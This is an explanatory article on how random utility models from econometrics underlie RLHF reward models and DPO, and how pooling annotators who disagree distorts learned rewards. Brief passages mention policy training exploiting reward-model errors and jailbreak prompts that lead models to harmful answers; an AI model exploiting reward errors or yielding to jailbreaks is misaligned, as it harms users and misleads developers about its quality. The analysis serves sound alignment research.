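# Learning rewards from annotators who disagree: what random utility econometrics implies

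## Random utility models and how they became reward models

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to an AI system's output. For large language models, developers usually fit it to human comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. They use many thousands of these comparisons to fit a model that can score any response, then train the language model to write responses that score highly.

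The logit is the usual formula for linking annotators' marks to the reward model's scores. Economists have used it since the 1970s to study how people choose between a car and a bus, or between two brands, and they have learned a good deal about where it fails. Many of these failures arise because the people choosing differ from one another, as annotators also do.

### The random utility model and the logit

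In a random utility model a person attaches a utility to every option and picks the option with the highest one. The utility of option $i$ has two parts:

$$U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The systematic part $V_i$ depends on things the analyst can describe, such as the fare of a bus or the accuracy of an answer. The random part $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else that affects the choice. Since the analyst cannot see $\varepsilon_i$, the model can only give the probability that option 1 is chosen over option 2, which is the probability that $\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_1 < V_1 - V_2$. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, use the same definition with a reward $r$ in place of $V$. Koyejo states in *Human Preference Models*, his Stanford course slides, that utility in choice models is called reward in reinforcement learning.

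To turn this into a number one has to assume a distribution for the random parts. The logit model assumes that they are independent and that each follows the same Gumbel distribution, whose cumulative distribution function, as NYU Stern's *Discrete Choice Modeling* gives it, is $F(\varepsilon) = \exp(-e^{-\varepsilon})$. The attraction of this choice is that the algebra works out. Hold $\varepsilon_1$ fixed for a moment. Option 1 wins if $\varepsilon_2$ is below $\varepsilon_1 + V_1 - V_2$, which happens with probability $F(\varepsilon_1 + V_1 - V_2)$. Now average over $\varepsilon_1$, whose density is $e^{-\varepsilon}\exp(-e^{-\varepsilon})$, and substitute $t = e^{-\varepsilon}$:

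$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\varepsilon} \exp(-e^{-\varepsilon}) \exp\!\left(-e^{-(\varepsilon + V_1 - V_2)}\right) d\varepsilon = \int_0^{\infty} \exp\!\left(-t\,[1 + e^{-(V_1 - V_2)}]\right) dt = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_1 - V_2)}}$$

The last expression is the logistic function of the utility difference, $\sigma(V_1 - V_2)$. A difference of 0 gives option 1 a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by $e^{V_1}$ gives $e^{V_1}/(e^{V_1} + e^{V_2})$, so the logit with two options is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians use to rank players from their match results.

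For more than two options, Bierlaire's EPFL lecture notes derive the probability of choosing option $i$ by comparing it with the best of the others. The maximum of several independent Gumbel utilities is also Gumbel, centred on the logarithm of the sum of their exponentiated systematic utilities (the logsum, which economists also use to measure welfare). This reduces the problem to two options and gives $P(i) = e^{V_i} / \sum_j e^{V_j}$.

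If the random parts are normal instead of Gumbel, the result is the probit model, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, examine what either version assumes about annotators. In their interpretation, every response has one fixed utility and each annotator adds a personal bias to it. Each annotator's comparison is then fully determined, and all the randomness comes from which annotator receives the pair. The randomness could equally be within the annotator, who might answer differently on another day. Both interpretations give the same formula and, if each annotator compares only one pair, the same data. But if 73% of the marks favour response 1, the first interpretation implies that 27% of people prefer the other response, while under the second everybody may prefer response 1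 and choose the other by mistake 27% of the time.

### From psychology to transport to machine learning

The two readings have separate histories. As Zeng and colleagues recount, researchers first used such models to describe how people tell apart perceptual stimuli, where the random part is naturally an error of perception. Thurstone also studied food preferences in the 1920s. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce worked from the rule that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer, which leads to the logit formula.

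The economist Daniel McFadden gave the random part of utility its other meaning, differences in taste between people. McFadden (2000) recalls in *Economic Choices* that before the 1960s, economists who applied their theory to data usually explained a market by a representative agent, one imaginary consumer who stood for everybody. McFadden started from a population with differing tastes. When people choose between a car and a bus, for example, the attributes of the two options set the tipping point in taste that separates those who choose the car from those who choose the bus. A choice probability is then the share of the population that chooses an option.

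McFadden tested the idea on the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a railway then under construction around San Francisco, and describes the test in Access Magazine. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed individual travellers, fitted logit models to their choices and forecast 6.3%. In 1975 the true figure was 6.2%. McFadden adds that the forecast was partly right for the wrong reasons, because the models overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would still take the bus. A model can fit well overall even when its coefficients are wrong, so a reward model that predicts annotators' choices well may still have wrong coefficients. The method later became standard in transport planning and marketing, and spread to finance and political science.

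Researchers brought the random utility model into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act so as to collect reward, because for many tasks nobody can write the reward down. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues had a human overseer compare short segments of a system's behaviour and learned a reward from the comparisons. Others then applied the approach to language models under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual practice there is the pooled logit, which fits one reward function to all annotators' comparisons as if they came from one person, and so brings back the representative agent.

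### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the procedure for language models. The procedure starts with a model that developers have already trained to imitate good answers. This model is the reference policy, where a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt.

**Collecting comparisons.** Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, since political positions change. The annotator preferred the second answer. The data point consists of the prompt $x$, the winning response $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$. It doesn't record why the annotator preferred the second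 answer, which was more accurate, more cautious and much longer.

**Fitting the reward.** Developers choose the reward function $r$ that makes the observed choices most probable under the logit, which amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{w,i}) - r(x_i, y_{l,i})\big)$$

This is maximum likelihood estimation of a binary logit, as Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*. The function $r$ is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. If developers train only that new layer, the reward is a weighted sum of the features that the network extracts from the text, and fitting it is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between two responses' features.

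Reward modelling relies heavily on the features of responses because the comparisons are so sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast it with Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote between the answers of two language models. At the time of their paper, Chatbot Arena had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, over 26,000 per model on average. In reward modelling, a response typically appears in only one comparison. That is too little data to estimate a separate utility for each response, so the estimates depend on texts with similar features having similar rewards.

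**Training the policy.** The developers now adjust the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Without the penalty the policy would drift towards responses that the reward model overrates. The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

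$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Zeng and colleagues note that this too is a model of choice from economics, in which a decision maker maximises expected utility less a cost of departing from some default behaviour. So the logit form turns up twice, once as a description of the annotators and once as the behaviour of the trained system.

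Rafailov and colleagues, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), found a shortcut. Solving the last equation for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log[\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)] + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from their difference. Put the rest into the cross-entropy loss and the reward model disappears. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ on the comparisons themselves, without reinforcement learning:

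$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO still uses the logit and one implicit reward for all annotators. As Rawat observes, it inherits the problem of whose preferences count.

### What choices cannot fix

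A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. In a random utility model, choices never identify the zero point or the unit of utility.

Choices don't determine the zero point of utility, because adding 5 to every option's utility leaves every choice the same. In reward learning, the shift can even differ from prompt to prompt, since annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt. Rawat gives an example in which an engine with low or high mileage can be kept or replaced. The true rewards for keeping and replacing it are 1.0 and −0.5 at low mileage, and 0.2 and −0.5 at high mileage. Recovering the rewards from the optimal policy by the DPO formula gives 0.24 and −1.26 at low mileage, and 0.30 and −0.40 at high mileage. The gap between the two actions is still 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage, but the levels have changed enough to reverse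 a comparison across contexts. Keeping the engine has a higher true reward at low mileage than at high mileage, but a lower recovered reward. Likewise, a score of 3 on one prompt and 2 on another is no evidence that the first response is better. To get a unique answer, the analyst has to fix the reward of one option by convention.

The unit causes more trouble. Suppose that an annotator values accuracy with weight $w_a$ and brevity with weight $w_b$, and that the random part is a standard Gumbel variable multiplied by a number $\nu$, the noise. If one response leads another by $\Delta a$ in accuracy and $\Delta b$ in brevity, the annotator prefers it with probability

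$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{w_a}{\nu}\,\Delta a + \frac{w_b}{\nu}\,\Delta b\right)$$

A logit coefficient is taste divided by noise, so the data identify only the ratios $w_a/\nu$ and $w_b/\nu$. Doubling both weights and the noise leaves every choice probability unchanged, so a small coefficient may belong to someone who cares little or to someone who chooses erratically. Econometricians usually refer to the inverse of the noise, called the scale, and set it to 1 by convention. EPFL's *Multinomial logit* warns students that a quantity the data cannot identify still exists. As the scale falls towards zero, choices approach a coin toss, and as it grows, the probability of choosing the better option approaches 1.

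The ratio of two coefficients can still be estimated, because the scale of the noise cancels. For a commuter, the coefficient on travel time divided by the coefficient on cost is the amount of money the person would pay to save a minute. For an annotator, $w_a/w_b$ is the amount of brevity the person would give up for one more unit of accuracy.

The unit may not matter for AI training. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, since its purpose is to find the good ones, and that any increasing transformation of the true reward would work. They therefore propose ordinary classifiers as a substitute for Bradley-Terry. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) stays closer to random utility. It keeps reward differences but estimates the curve that turns them into probabilities, whereas the logit fixes that curve in advance.

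Only the order of the rewards matters for choosing the best of a few responses. Their scale matters in policy training with a KL penalty, because the optimal policy depends on $r/\beta$, so halving all rewards has the same effect as doubling the penalty. If the noise were the same for every prompt, a developer could correct for the scale by tuning $\beta$. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the noise vary from prompt to prompt and show that binary choices then reveal only the reward gap divided by that prompt's noise. A nearly even split among annotators can therefore mean that two responses are about equally good or that the task was unclear. A single $\beta$ cannot correct for this on some prompts without distorting others. The scale also matters when averaging utilities over people.

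### Three ways a single logit can be wrong

Two invented annotators, Ada and Ben, serve as an example. Ada gives accuracy a weight of 2 and brevity a weight of 1, and Ben does the reverse. They compare a long response with a short one. The long response is one unit better on accuracy and one unit worse on brevity. Both annotators have noise of 1 at first.

Annotators can disagree because their tastes differ. Ada's utility for the long response is 1 higher than for the other response, so she picks the long one 73% of the time. Ben's is 1 lower, so he picks it 27% of the time. If both contribute equally many comparisons, the long response is chosen in half of them, and a pooled logit gives the two responses the same reward, which describes neither person. Economists call differences in the weights people place on a response's attributes taste heterogeneity. It is harder to work out what a pooled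 reward converges to in less symmetrical cases.

*Scale differs.* Now suppose Ben is tired and has noise of 4. His weights have not changed, but his logit coefficients drop to 0.25 for accuracy and 0.5 for brevity, and he picks the long response 44% of the time. When his choices are pooled with Ada's, the long response wins 58% of the time. It now has the higher reward, even though neither annotator's tastes have changed, because Ada's choices are less noisy and so count for more. An analyst who fitted a separate logit to each annotator could wrongly conclude that Ada cares more about brevity than Ben does, since her coefficient on it (1) is now larger than his (0.5). This is called scale heterogeneity, and it can arise between tasks as well as between people. As *Circumventing the problem of the scale* points out, it makes the estimated coefficients vary even where tastes are fixed.

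*Random parts are correlated.* Add a third response, a close paraphrase of the short one, and suppose there is almost no noise, so that Ada always picks the long response and Ben picks either short one with equal probability. An analyst who does not know which annotator is answering sees every pair split evenly. The logit therefore gives all three responses equal utility and predicts that each will win a third of three-way choices, but the long response wins half and the short ones a quarter each. The prediction fails because the logit treats the random parts of the responses' utilities as independent, while Ben's preference for brevity, which the analyst has left in the random part, raises both short responses together.

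Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) use an older version of this example, with red and blue buses, in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. They prove that when utilities are normally distributed, no number of pairwise comparisons can reveal the correlations between them, but choices of the best of three options can.

As the last example shows, the three faults overlap. Differences in taste that a model leaves out appear as correlation between the random parts of similar options' utilities.

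### Where annotators are unlike commuters

A travel study uses choices that people really made between options with a few named attributes and a price, whereas annotators judge long texts that have no price.

A transport researcher decides in advance that fare, minutes and walking distance matter, so each coefficient has a plain meaning. In reward learning, the attributes are the internal features of a network, which have no names. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, one of Meta's language models, has 4,096 of them. Real annotation data do not offer two tidy weights like Ada's and Ben's. Econometricians routinely describe how three coefficients vary across a population, but describing how thousands vary is a different problem.

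The lack of a price may be a bigger problem. Dividing a commuter's coefficients by the coefficient on cost cancels the scale of the noise and expresses everything in money, so analysts can compare valuations across commuters. Annotators give up nothing when they mark a response, so there is no cost coefficient to divide by. An analyst therefore needs a further assumption to say that Ada prefers the accurate answer more strongly than Ben prefers the short one.

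In a set of slides, Koyejo distinguishes revealed preferences, which come from what people did, from stated preferences, which come from experiments. Koyejo calls revealed preferences potentially more accurate, because people may respond poorly to hypothetical questions. Annotations are mostly stated preferences, since annotators seldom have to rely on the response they choose. McFadden nevertheless credits well-structured hypothetical questions with much better forecasts of the demand for new products. But McFadden's team could check its forecasts by interviewing the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running. The usual check on a trained language model, by contrast, is its win rate in further comparisons, judged by human raters or another model, according to Zeng and colleagues. Errors in the estimates also have different effects. A wrong coefficient in McFadden's models could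 make a forecast of behaviour less accurate. Policy training searches for the texts that the reward model scores highest, so it favours errors that raise the score.

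## What a single reward model learns when annotators want different things

Collecting more comparisons reduces some errors in a reward model, but not the error that comes from pooling annotators with different tastes. That error is easiest to see with unlimited data, when sampling error is gone.

### Two groups and one pair of responses

Suppose that 70% of annotators favour response 1 over response 2 by 1 unit of utility, and the other 30% favour response 2 by 5 units. Everybody has noise of 1. Average utility favours response 2, since 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8. Annotators in the larger group pick response 1 with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.731$, and those in the smaller group with probability $\sigma(-5) = 0.007$. The share of marks for response 1 is therefore

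$$0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.007 = 0.514$$

The pooled logit has to match this share with a single reward difference $r$. Its loss on the pair is $-0.514 \log \sigma(r) - 0.486 \log(1 - \sigma(r))$. The derivative is $\sigma(r) - 0.514$, so the loss is lowest at $r = \log(0.514/0.486) \approx +0.06$. Response 1 gets the higher reward, although average utility favours response 2 by 0.8.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) lets the minority's dislike grow without limit in the same example. If the 30% dislike response 1 by 100 units, average utility falls to −29.3, but the fitted reward difference is still about +0.05. An annotator with a mild preference already picks the favoured response 73% of the time. A stronger preference can raise that to at most 100%, and the choice data can't reflect any further increase in its strength.

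*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a company that trains an assistant for college applicants on its customers' comparisons. Most customers come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Low-income applicants need that information badly, but they are a minority, so the company ends up training the assistant to mention the grant less.

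Even a fitted difference of 0.06 can have a large effect after policy training, which multiplies the odds between two responses by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the fitted difference and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.05$, the trained model's odds of giving response 1 roughly triple. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, warn in general terms that a light penalty can magnify small aggregation errors in this way.

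### How much each annotator counts

A reward model scores responses by their features, so one set of coefficients has to serve all pairs at once. Let $d$ be the vector of feature differences between two responses, $w_i$ the logit coefficients of annotator $i$, and $\hat w$ the pooled coefficients. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the first-order condition

$$\mathbb{E}_d\big[\sigma(\hat w \cdot d)\, d\big] = \mathbb{E}_d\big[\mathbb{E}_i[\sigma(w_i \cdot d)]\, d\big]$$

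The left side contains the choice shares the pooled model predicts, and the right side contains the actual shares. Fitting makes the two agree on average, with each pair weighted by its feature differences, and average utility doesn't appear in the condition.

Aouad and colleagues solve it for the case where feature differences follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. They use Stein's lemma, by which $\mathbb{E}[g(d)\,d] = \Sigma\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla g(d)]$ for any smooth function $g$ that does not grow too fast. The gradient of $\sigma(w \cdot d)$ is $\sigma'(w \cdot d)\, w$. Applying the lemma to both sides and cancelling $\Sigma$ leaves

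$$\mathbb{E}_d\big[\sigma'(\hat w \cdot d)\big]\, \hat w = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\mathbb{E}_d\big[\sigma'(w_i \cdot d)\big]\, w_i\Big]$$

The factor in front of $\hat w$ is a positive number, so the pooled coefficients point in the direction of a weighted mean of the annotators' coefficients. The weight on each annotator is the average of $\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is the variance of that annotator's choice. This weight is 0.25 for an annotator who picks either option with equal probability and close to zero for one who is nearly certain, so decided annotators count for less than they would in a plain average.

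How much less depends on the strength of their preferences. For features with a variance of 1, the weights come out as follows.

| Length of the annotator's coefficient vector | Weight | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| 5 | 0.075 | 0.376 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.393 |

Annotators with the strongest preferences still influence the pooled logit in the limit, so Aouad and colleagues go too far in concluding that they have no influence. These annotators' weight falls to zero, but the vector it multiplies grows at the same rate, so their contribution (the last column) levels off at about 0.40. Someone with preferences five times as strong as another annotator's has about 1.8 times the influence, and doubling the strength again adds less than 5%. The two-group result also holds over a whole range of pairs. If 70% of annotators have a coefficient of 1 on some feature and 30% have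 −5, the majority contributes 0.7 × 0.207 = 0.145 and the minority contributes 0.3 × 0.376 = 0.113 in the opposite direction, so the pooled coefficient is positive.

Aouad and colleagues simulated 200 people to see how large the distortion might be in practice. For each one, they gave GPT-4o-mini a summary of a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions and asked for the probability that this person would prefer one response to another. They did this for 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, then fitted each simulated person's coefficients on 2,880 features taken from a language model. Since they knew everyone's coefficients, they could compare the pooled logit with the true average. The pooled logit's coefficient vector was 63° away from the average vector, and it ranked about 12% of pairs differently from average utility. When they raised the variance of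 the coefficients twelvefold, that share grew to 18%.

Some of the 63° probably comes from finite data, since the comparisons had to determine 2,880 coefficients. If responses differed equally in every direction, an error of 63° would put 35% of pairs in the wrong order, not 12%. Most of the error must therefore lie along directions in which these answers rarely differ. This is only partly reassuring, because policy training may produce responses that do differ along those directions.

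### Why the ratios of coefficients don't survive

In the 1980s, econometricians studied a simpler form of this problem, which is how a logit's coefficients change when the analyst omits a variable that affects people's choices. Omitting a variable that is uncorrelated with the others does not bias the remaining coefficients in a linear regression, but it shrinks them all in a logit, an effect known as attenuation. *Robustness of Logit Analysis* (Cramer 2007) explains that the omitted variable adds to the noise, and every logit coefficient is divided by the scale of the noise.

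Adonis Yatchew and Zvi Griliches worked out the size of the effect in 1985. The noise in a logit comparison has a variance of $\pi^2/3 \approx 3.29$. If the omitted variable adds variance $v$ to utility, every remaining coefficient is multiplied by roughly

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + v/3.29}}$$

In simulations with $v = 3.29$, where the formula gives a shrinkage factor of about 0.7, Cramer found an average of 0.66 over 100 samples. The factor was lowest, at 0.61, when the omitted variable split the sample into two equal groups. Since all coefficients shrink by the same factor, their ratios don't change, and adjusting the KL penalty can offset the shrinkage.

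Paul Ruud had proved a related result in 1983. If an analyst assumes the wrong distribution for the noise, the estimated coefficients are still correct up to a common factor, provided the features meet a linearity condition, which normally distributed features do.

Both results require the omitted part to be independent of the features, as when some commuters simply like trains. They don't cover annotators with different tastes, because an annotator's taste multiplies the features. If $\bar w$ is the average of the annotators' coefficients $w_i$, the pooled model leaves out $(w_i - \bar w) \cdot d$, which is large for pairs that differ a lot on a feature the annotators value differently and small for the rest.

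Suppose that every annotator gives accuracy a weight of 1, while half give length a weight of 3 and half a weight of −1. The average annotator values the two features equally. With independent normal features of variance 1, the variance weights are 0.110 for annotators who like length and 0.182 for those who don't. The pooled coefficients are then proportional to

$$0.110 \times (1, 3) + 0.182 \times (1, -1) = (0.292,\ 0.149)$$

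with accuracy first. The pooled reward gives length only half the weight of accuracy, because people disagree about length and agree about accuracy. Collecting more comparisons would not change this, and neither would adjusting the penalty.

Tastes in this example are symmetric around their average, so symmetry alone isn't enough to preserve the ratios. Aouad and colleagues give a condition that is enough, again for normally distributed features. Among annotators who hold the average view equally strongly, departures from it in any other direction must be as common as the opposite departures. The example violates this condition because annotators who like length also hold the average view more strongly.

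Ordinary testing can miss these problems, and another of Cramer's findings explains why. Leaving out the variable shrank the coefficients, but the average effect of the remaining variable on the probability of a choice stayed at 0.129. Likewise, in the two-group example, the pooled model predicts that response 1 will win 51.4% of new comparisons, which is exactly right. Accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore doesn't reveal that the reward has the wrong sign.

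### The Borda count

So far the reward has been a weighted sum of features. A fully flexible reward model can instead fit a separate reward for every response to a prompt. Even with unlimited data, it doesn't converge to average utility, but its ranking of responses can be described exactly.

Suppose the developer draws the responses for comparison from a distribution $D$. The first-order condition now holds for each response $y$ separately:

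$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[P(y \text{ beats } z)\big]$$

The right side is the average probability that annotators prefer $y$ to the responses it is compared with, called its Borda count after the voting rule. The left side increases with $r(y)$ when the other rewards are fixed, so of any two responses, the one with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward.

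Halpern and colleagues give this short proof. They trace the equation back to Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who all assumed that a single logit model had produced the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF with annotators who differ. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that it also holds for DPO, where the ratio of the trained policy's probabilities to the reference policy's ranks responses by Borda count.

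The Borda count is easiest to interpret when annotators choose without noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it then replaces each annotator's utility for a response with the share of responses that the annotator ranks lower, and averages these shares across annotators. An annotator's lowest-ranked response therefore gets the same score from that annotator whether it is slightly annoying or ruinous.

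They also tested pooling on real annotations. In one of Anthropic's datasets, some raters judged which of two answers was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. The test used jailbreaks, prompts that trick a language model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model fitted only to the helpfulness comparisons scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52% of these prompts, compared with 4% for a model fitted only to the harmlessness comparisons and 25% for a model fitted to both. The pooled model was fitted without information about which question each rater was answering, so its scores could not let harm override helpfulness.

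Some developers collect several marks for each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many pairwise majority contests they win. This discards still more information about strength of preference. With enough annotators, it turns the 51.4% share in the two-group example into a unanimous label for response 1.

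### Which responses the annotators compared

The Borda count depends on $D$, the mix of responses that the developer chose to compare. If a single logit had produced the choices, every mix would give the same rewards. But when annotators differ, the mix can change which response ranks first, even with unlimited data.

Shirali and colleagues show this with two equally large groups and three responses.

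| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average utility and wins both of its direct comparisons, with 50.2% of the marks against response 1 and 52.0% against response 3. But response 1 beats response 3 with 57.5%, and this larger margin helps response 1 more when response 3 appears more often.

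In Shirali and colleagues' example, responses 1 and 2 appear equally often. Response 2 gets the highest reward when response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but response 1 does when that share is 4%. The switch happens at about 3.7%. Majority opinion agrees with average utility on every pair, so the reversal is not caused by a majority outvoting a minority.

This example is unusually sensitive because the top two responses are nearly tied. Shirali and colleagues therefore turned to surveys by the Pew Research Center. One asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from A (very likely) to D (not at all likely). The researchers treated these options as responses, estimated the utility of each for Republicans, Democrats and people who leaned to neither party, and then calculated the rankings.

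When all four options are sampled equally often, the Borda count ranks C first, although C is the second or third choice of each group. Average utility ranks D first. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between options is enough to change the Borda winner.

They chose this question as an illustration, but they also counted how often the problem occurs. Some change in the sampling mix could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 survey questions (20%), and could change the top option for 136. In half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to alter the ranking. For the other 80% of questions, the ranking was the same under every mix that included all the options. The pairwise comparisons were calculated, because nobody in the surveys compared options in pairs. The questions also had only a handful of answers, whereas a language model can give countless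 responses to a prompt.

In RLHF, a language model usually writes the responses being compared, so the rewards depend partly on which responses it tends to produce. If it often writes the same answer in many slightly different wordings, that answer makes up a larger part of $D$. Halpern and colleagues note that the number of these near-duplicates often reflects how developers sampled and filtered the responses as much as what people prefer.

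### Better features leave the disagreement in place

Real reward models score responses using learned features. This makes them more flexible than a weighted sum of a few named features, but they still can't set each response's reward independently. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study what happens as the learned features become richer.

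They start from the excess loss, the amount by which the reward model's cross-entropy exceeds that of a perfect forecast of the choice shares. Let $p$ be the actual share for a pair, and let $\tilde p$ be the average share over all pairs that the features cannot tell apart from it. The excess loss then splits exactly into two parts:

$$L(r) - L^* = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]$$

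where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two rewards. The first part, the embedding loss, arises when two responses have the same features but annotators treat them differently. The second, the agreement cost, arises when no set of scores can reproduce the choice shares.

Three equally large groups of annotators can have preferences that no single reward model can match. Suppose one group ranks three responses 1, 2, 3, another 2, 3, 1, and the last 3, 1, 2. Two thirds of annotators then prefer response 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. To match these shares, the rewards in a logit model would have to differ by log 2, or about 0.69, in favor of the preferred response in each pair. Those three differences add up to 2.08, but reward differences around a cycle always add up to zero. The best-fitting logit therefore gives all three responses the same reward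 and predicts an even split for every pair.

Now suppose the features can't distinguish response 1 from response 3. The best fit is again three equal rewards, with the same total loss, but this loss now counts as embedding loss because the cycle can't be detected from the features.

Dong and colleagues prove that richer features never increase the embedding loss and never reduce a lower bound on the agreement cost. They fitted reward models to ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot dialogues. As they added features, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features, so they conclude that a representation can be too rich.

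That conclusion needs a qualification, because with unlimited data and exact fitting, extra features cannot raise the lowest achievable loss. The scoring function could ignore them. Where the total did rise, something else must have contributed, such as imperfect fitting or their theorem's limit on reward differences. The shift from one part of the loss to the other is better supported. A better network will separate responses that an older one confused, so a larger share of the remaining loss will be disagreement that no single score can express.

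Dong and colleagues also model repeated rounds of training in which highly rewarded responses become more common in the next round's comparisons. Neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to fall from one round to the next. The process stops changing only when all the responses in the data have the same reward, so the reward model no longer ranks them.

### When pooling is good enough

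How much harm pooling does depends on how much annotators differ. Let $m$ be the average utility difference between two responses, and $v$ the variance of that difference across annotators. Shirali and colleagues expand the choice share around $m$:

$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[\sigma(\Delta u_i)\big] \approx \sigma(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(m)\, v$$

where $\Delta u_i$ is annotator $i$'s utility difference. The pooled logit in effect keeps only the first term. The second derivative $\sigma''$ never exceeds 0.096 in size, so if annotators' utility differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the correction is at most about 1.2 percentage points. It also pulls the share towards 50%, which is attenuation again. In the two-group example the variance is 7.56, far too large for the approximation to mean anything.

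Disagreement can reverse the order of a single pair only if it is also lopsided, as when a minority feels much more strongly than the majority. Aouad and colleagues prove that if utilities are distributed symmetrically around their average, the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility in every pair, and they base their estimator on this result. Even then, a pooled logit can get the coefficients wrong, as the earlier example with length and accuracy shows.

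Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling ranks all responses by average utility if each annotator's departures from that average are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for every response. Random slips of judgement would meet this condition, but tastes usually wouldn't, because someone who dislikes long answers dislikes all of them.

One experiment suggests that pooling labels can reduce accuracy only modestly even when annotators' tastes clearly conflict. Shirali and colleagues relabelled chatbot conversations as if the annotators were of three kinds, preferring long, medium or short texts. They then trained Llama-3-8B as a reward model on the pooled labels. Its rankings matched average utility on 89.6% of test pairs. When they instead labelled each pair by consensus among all three kinds of annotator and adjusted the loss to match, agreement rose to 93.9%.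 For DPO the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%, so most of its errors had a cause other than pooling. However, the simulated annotators cared only about length, and the experiment did not cover the case where pooling does worst, in which one group feels far more strongly than the others.

A developer might also want the Borda count for its own sake. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring broadly acceptable responses over those that some people love and others hate. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The long and short summaries tie for the highest average utility, but the medium one has the highest Borda count. Shirali and colleagues say this promotes mediocrity, but it could equally be a sensible compromise for a summary that everybody has to read.

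There are reasons to be wary of using average utility instead. Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that giving full weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Averaging also requires a common unit for different people's preferences, which comparisons don't supply. Whether average utility is the right target at all is a question about welfare. Still, some applicants needed to hear about the Pell Grant, which is a reason not to treat the Borda count as a neutral default.

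Even a developer who prefers the Borda count has to decide which alternatives to compare each response against. Ordinarily nobody decides this, and the alternatives are whatever the language model produced when the developers collected their comparisons.

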